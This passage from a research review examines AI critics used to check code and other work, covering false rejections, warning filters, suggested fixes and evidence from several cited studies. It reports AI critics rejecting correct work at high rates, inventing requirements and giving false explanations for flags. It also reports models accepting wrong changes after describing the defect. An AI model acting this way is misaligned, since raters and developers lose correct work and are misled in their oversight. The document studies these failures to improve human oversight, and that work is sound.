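Other critics reject correct work outright, which a severity cutoff would not catch. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models judge 114 pairs of hardware designs written as code. Each pair had a correct and a buggy version for the same specification, and the models saw one version at a time. In total, the models missed 59 bugs and rejected 325 correct designs. Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but the share of correct designs that a model rejected ranged from 2% to 59%.

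Half the designs in the test were buggy, and about 80% of the rejections were correct. If only one design in ten were buggy, about 31% of the rejections would be correct.

A confidence threshold might not help much either. Mahmud asked three of the models about each design five times, and in 93–94% of cases all five answers were the same. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker used agreement between runs as its confidence score. For Mahmud's three models, that score would have been 100% on nearly every design, so even the strictest threshold could have hidden flags on at most 7% of them. Some models improved when they had to trace the logic and give a reason before their verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, and most of the improvement in these models came from rejecting fewer correct designs.

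Some models rejected buggy designs for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 flagged 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. An engineer who checked one of its false explanations might dismiss the flag and approve the buggy design.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the use of AI to filter warnings from other tools. The test used 200 warnings about Android driver software, of which 40 pointed to confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms. GPT-5.5 removed between 11 and 18 of the 40 warnings that pointed to confirmed bugs, depending on the method.

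A filter can mistake a correct warning for a false one. In one real bug, the code checks that a number is no greater than 16 before using it, but some large negative numbers pass the check and become 17 when the program converts them to a shorter format. The check makes a warning that the number could be too large look false, and an earlier AI filter and a manual review had both missed the bug.

EVIDENT uses a language model to write a small program that reproduces the conditions around the suspicious code. A conventional analyser, rather than the model, then determines whether the error could occur under those conditions. EVIDENT removes a warning only if the program passes a set of checks and the analyser rules the error out. With four language models, it removed 49–64% of the false alarms and none of the confirmed bugs. With GPT-5.5, 98 warnings remained, and the share that were real rose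 from 20% to 41%.

Letting GPT-5.5 decide gave an overall accuracy 2.0 to 5.5 percentage points higher than EVIDENT's. That comparison is misleading because accuracy treats discarding a real bug and keeping a false alarm as equal errors. EVIDENT's accuracy with GPT-5.5, calculated from the published counts, was 71%, while a filter that discarded all 200 warnings would score 80%.

EVIDENT was tested on only 40 bugs, so its true loss rate could still be several per cent. It also depends on an analyser that can rule out certain programming errors for every input to the small program. No equivalent check exists for critiques of medical advice or essays, so a filter for those would have to rely on a model's judgment. With GPT-5.5, that approach lost more than a quarter of the real bugs.

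## Suggested fixes and alternatives

A flag that gets past a developer's filters can come with a proposed fix. For example, the earlier function should add up the whole numbers from 1 to n but leaves out n. A critic could just write "The loop stops too early", or it could add "Change range(1, n) to range(1, n + 1)". The fix makes the claim concrete, and a rater who can run the code can test it. For n = 3, the function returns 3 before the change and 6 after it. For a vaguer complaint, such as that an answer is too blunt, a rewritten sentence may be the clearest way to show what the critic means.

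A fix also shows how much has to change, but the size of the change is a poor guide to the severity of the problem. In the drug-dose program, one added line might prevent a tenfold overdose, while correcting a misspelled variable name could take forty edits.

The drawback of a suggested fix is that the rater has to check it too. A critic could correctly flag the loop but propose "range(0, n)", which still leaves out n. A rater who sees that this changes nothing might dismiss the flag as well. A fix that works can also distract the rater from other errors. For example, replacing Prague in the Danube answer still leaves Bratislava missing.

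### Meta's fixes for review comments

In *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025) measured how AI-written fixes affected reviewers' time at Meta. When a reviewer asked for a change in a comment, an AI system wrote the code for it. If the code passed automatic checks, a preview appeared below the comment.

The company ran two randomised trials in late 2024, each comparing engineers who had fixes from GPT-4o with engineers who had none. In the first, reviewers saw the fixes in full. In the second, authors still saw the fixes, but reviewers had to open a collapsed display to see them.

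| | Fixes visible to reviewers | Fixes collapsed for reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time a code change spent in review | +5.5% | +0.4% |
| Time reviewers spent looking at it | +6.7% | +1.2% |
| Total time until the review closed | +3.0% | +0.3% |
| Share of comments asking for a change where the author applied the fix | 10.7% | 10.5% |

In the first trial, only the first two increases were statistically significant. Reviews took longer when more fixes were shown, even if reviewers neither accepted nor rejected them. Reviewers said they felt they had to check the AI's code before approving the change. Collapsing the fixes had no clear effect on how often authors used them.

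The second trial is only limited evidence that collapsing the fixes removed the delay. The published p-values imply that the true change in viewing time was plausibly anywhere between a 4% drop and a 7% rise. Meta also didn't compare the two displays in a single trial.

Maddila and colleagues distinguish between authors and reviewers. A good fix does part of the job for an author, who has to produce working code, but any fix is more code to read for a reviewer, who has to decide whether the code is acceptable. At Google, reviewers see and approve AI fixes before authors do. Maddila and colleagues doubt that reviewers should take on this responsibility.

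Raters who score AI answers for training are like Meta's reviewers in that they usually submit a judgment, not a repaired answer. But Meta's reviewers had written the comments themselves, so they already knew what was wrong. A rater reading an AI critique has to check whether the flaw exists, and a suggested fix might make that quicker. Meta's trials can't show whether it would, and they didn't measure whether reviewers caught more or fewer bugs.

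Other evidence for fixes also tends to come from studies of authors. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 22,000 comments by AI review tools in 178 software projects. Code authors were more likely to change their code after comments that were concise or contained code snippets. Such comments may be easier to act on, so the result doesn't show that they were more often right or that they would help a reviewer judge the code.

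### Correct and misleading repairs

Experiments on debugging show that people readily adopt a fix that looks right. *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?* (Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun, 2024) reports an experiment in which 40 computer science students each tried to repair four real defects in Java programs. The students always had the program's tests, and for some defects they also had a suggested repair that passed them all. Some suggestions were correct, while others left part of the defect in place, and the students didn't know which kind they had.

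Eladawy and colleagues found that 93.3% of students repaired the defect when given a correct suggestion. When the suggestion was misleading, 67.5% submitted a repair that passed the tests but didn't fully work. A misleading suggestion cut the odds of success by 65% compared with having only the tests. The students rated misleading suggestions as lower in quality but often submitted a faulty repair anyway, and there was no sign that programming experience helped. On average, they rated their likelihood of using tools that suggest repairs in future at 9 out of 10.

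A suggested repair also shows where the fault is, which may account for part of the benefit. *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* (Cambronero, Shen et al., 2019) separated the effect of the repair from the effect of knowing the location by telling all 12 participants which line was faulty. Six of them also received five possible repairs for each of two bugs. All five repairs for each bug passed the tests, but only one was correct.

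This study comes close to comparing flags alone with flags plus suggested fixes, and the suggestions didn't help. The groups with and without suggestions submitted about the same number of correct repairs and took about the same time. Seven of the 12 repairs from the group with suggestions were unchanged copies of a suggestion, and few participants picked the correct one. For one bug, the correct repair disabled a whole section of code, but participants spent only about 3% of their time on repairs that made such large changes.

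With 12 participants, Cambronero and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and their test was hard, with four wrong suggestions for every correct one. Results were better with better suggestions. In the 95-participant experiment in *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids*, people given a single high-quality repair fixed more bugs than people told only which part of the program to look in. That comparison again doesn't separate the effect of the repair from the effect of more precise information about the bug's location. *Interactive Patch Filtering as Debugging Aid* (2020) reports that even incorrect repairs could help developers if the repairs changed the faulty code and were partly right.

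### When the critic has to propose a fix

Asking an AI critic for a fix can change what it flags. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models short programs with a description of what each program should do. Every task had a correct and a buggy version, and the models couldn't run the code. One prompt asked only whether the program met the description. A second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and, if the answer was no, a corrected program.

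The table gives the share of correct programs that each model rejected on HumanEval, one of the three test sets.

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

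Adding the fix had a more consistent effect across the models than adding the explanation. For the same four models, but not for Llama, the fix raised the share of correct programs that were rejected on all three test sets. The explanation raised that share in some cases and lowered it in others, though GPT-4o's largest jump came with the explanation.

On HumanEval, all five models also accepted fewer buggy programs when they had to explain and fix than when they gave only a verdict. But the increase in rejected correct programs could be much larger. On the largest test set, GPT-4o accepted at most 19 fewer buggy programs with the full prompt than with the shortest one, but it rejected 451 correct programs instead of 184.

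Jin and Chen's full prompt asked for the verdict first, so the model answered before writing an explanation or a fix. Merely requesting them seems to have shifted the answer. Only a "no" required further work, which may have suggested that "no" was the expected answer. The order may also matter, since some models in Mahmud's test of hardware designs rejected fewer correct designs when they had to reason before giving a verdict. A developer who wants fixes could let the critic decide what to flag and then request the fixes separately, but none of Jin and Chen's three prompts divided the task this way.

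In almost half of the false rejections, the model wrongly identified a logic error in the program, often without an example to support it. Another 14% were based on invented requirements, and few were nitpicks. No human raters took part, but a false rejection could be especially persuasive to them when it comes with a complete rewritten program.

Jin and Chen also used the models' fixes, including unnecessary ones, to check rejections. They ran the original program and the fix on the same tests. They overturned the rejection if the two behaved identically or if the original passed and the fix failed, and kept it if only the fix passed. Averaged over the five models, this reduced the share of correct HumanEval programs rejected from 54.8% to 16.3%, but some models accepted slightly more buggy programs.

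This result overstates the filter's usefulness, because the filter used the test set's own tests, which largely determine whether a program counts as correct. A developer with such tests could run them without a critic. Comparing a program's output before and after a fix might still help raters. An interface could show that the function returned 3 before the fix and 6 after it, and a rater who knows that 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 could confirm the flag without reading the code.

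The models in this study are no longer current, and newer ones can err in the other direction. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on plausible but wrong changes to Django, a web programming framework. In many of the reviews that accepted a wrong change, the model had described the defect. A rater who saw only the verdict would miss that description.

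### Alternatives for business users

An interface can also show other ways to do a task without claiming that anything is wrong. Virk and Liu (2025) tested this in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* with marketing and sales professionals who had no professional experience in programming or data science. An AI had analysed 27 weeks of sales data for a fictional television company. Participants read a plain-language account of its methods and results for eight tasks and listed any shortcomings. Each task came with a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best performers earned a bonus.

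In a preliminary survey, ten people who read ordinary paragraphs missed many serious flaws, including some that required no technical knowledge to spot. Virk and Liu thought the AI's decisions might be hard to notice in running text, or that readers might not realise the AI could have chosen differently. In a second survey, 18 people therefore read accounts divided into clear steps. For half of the tasks, each step also came with two alternatives and their advantages and drawbacks.

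The steps clearly seemed to help with only one flaw. The task was to find how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI had tested only $1,000. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps noticed this, compared with five of ten in the preliminary survey. When the account also listed alternatives, only four of nine noticed.

These samples are too small to show whether the format made a difference. If it made none, a gap at least as large as eight of nine against five of ten would still appear about one time in seven. The second survey also used newly generated answers, so formatting wasn't the only difference between it and the preliminary survey.

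Alternatives often had little effect even when they directly indicated a shortcoming. In one task, the AI judged its sales forecasts by a mean squared error of about 134 million, a figure that means little to a marketing manager. One alternative was a more intuitive measure of how well a model fits, which runs from 0 to 100%. Yet participants found more flaws in this task when they weren't shown the alternatives. Two people said the alternatives were too technical.

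On four of the other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws by a wide margin, but these weren't the flaws the alternatives addressed. Seeing other options may have prompted people to question the whole analysis. Virk and Liu call this early evidence because the sample was small and the mechanism is unclear.

Alternatives are harder for raters to evaluate than fixes. "Change the range to n + 1" implies that the current range is wrong, but raters given a list of other methods must compare them with the AI's choice to decide whether it was a mistake. The survey participants often couldn't make that comparison. Expert raters might be able to, but the survey included none.

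### Critiques that guide a model's revision

The case for suggesting fixes is stronger when a model has to revise the work. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model drafted detailed video captions. People with experience in fields such as filmmaking critiqued the drafts, and the model used the critiques to write better captions. The experts revised their critiques until the resulting captions were accurate.

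The researchers then damaged the critiques in several ways and trained a model on each version. For example, they removed a fix by shortening "the man is wearing black, not white" to "the man is not wearing white".

| Critiques used in training | Caption score | Chose the better of two captions | Critique score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Fixes removed | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
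| A needed correction left out | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| A false point included | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |

Removing the fixes lowered scores considerably, though less than leaving out corrections or including false ones. The caption and critique scores measure how closely the model's wording matches the experts'. The experts' critiques contained fixes, so a model trained on critiques without fixes would lose points for that difference alone.

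These results don't show that fixes help a person judge a caption. A model given only the critique that the man isn't wearing white still has to infer the colour, but a rater watching the video can see that "white" is wrong whether or not the critique gives the right colour. Also, people wrote these critiques and a model used them, which is the reverse of AI-assisted rating.

A developer might therefore pass fixes to the model that revises an answer but keep them collapsed for the rater, as Meta did for its reviewers. Someone would still need to check the fixes, because a model can follow bad guidance as readily as the students followed misleading repairs. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), AI editors worked better when each comment quoted the line it concerned. When a comment quoted the wrong line, the editors followed the quotation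 even if the comment's text named the right code.
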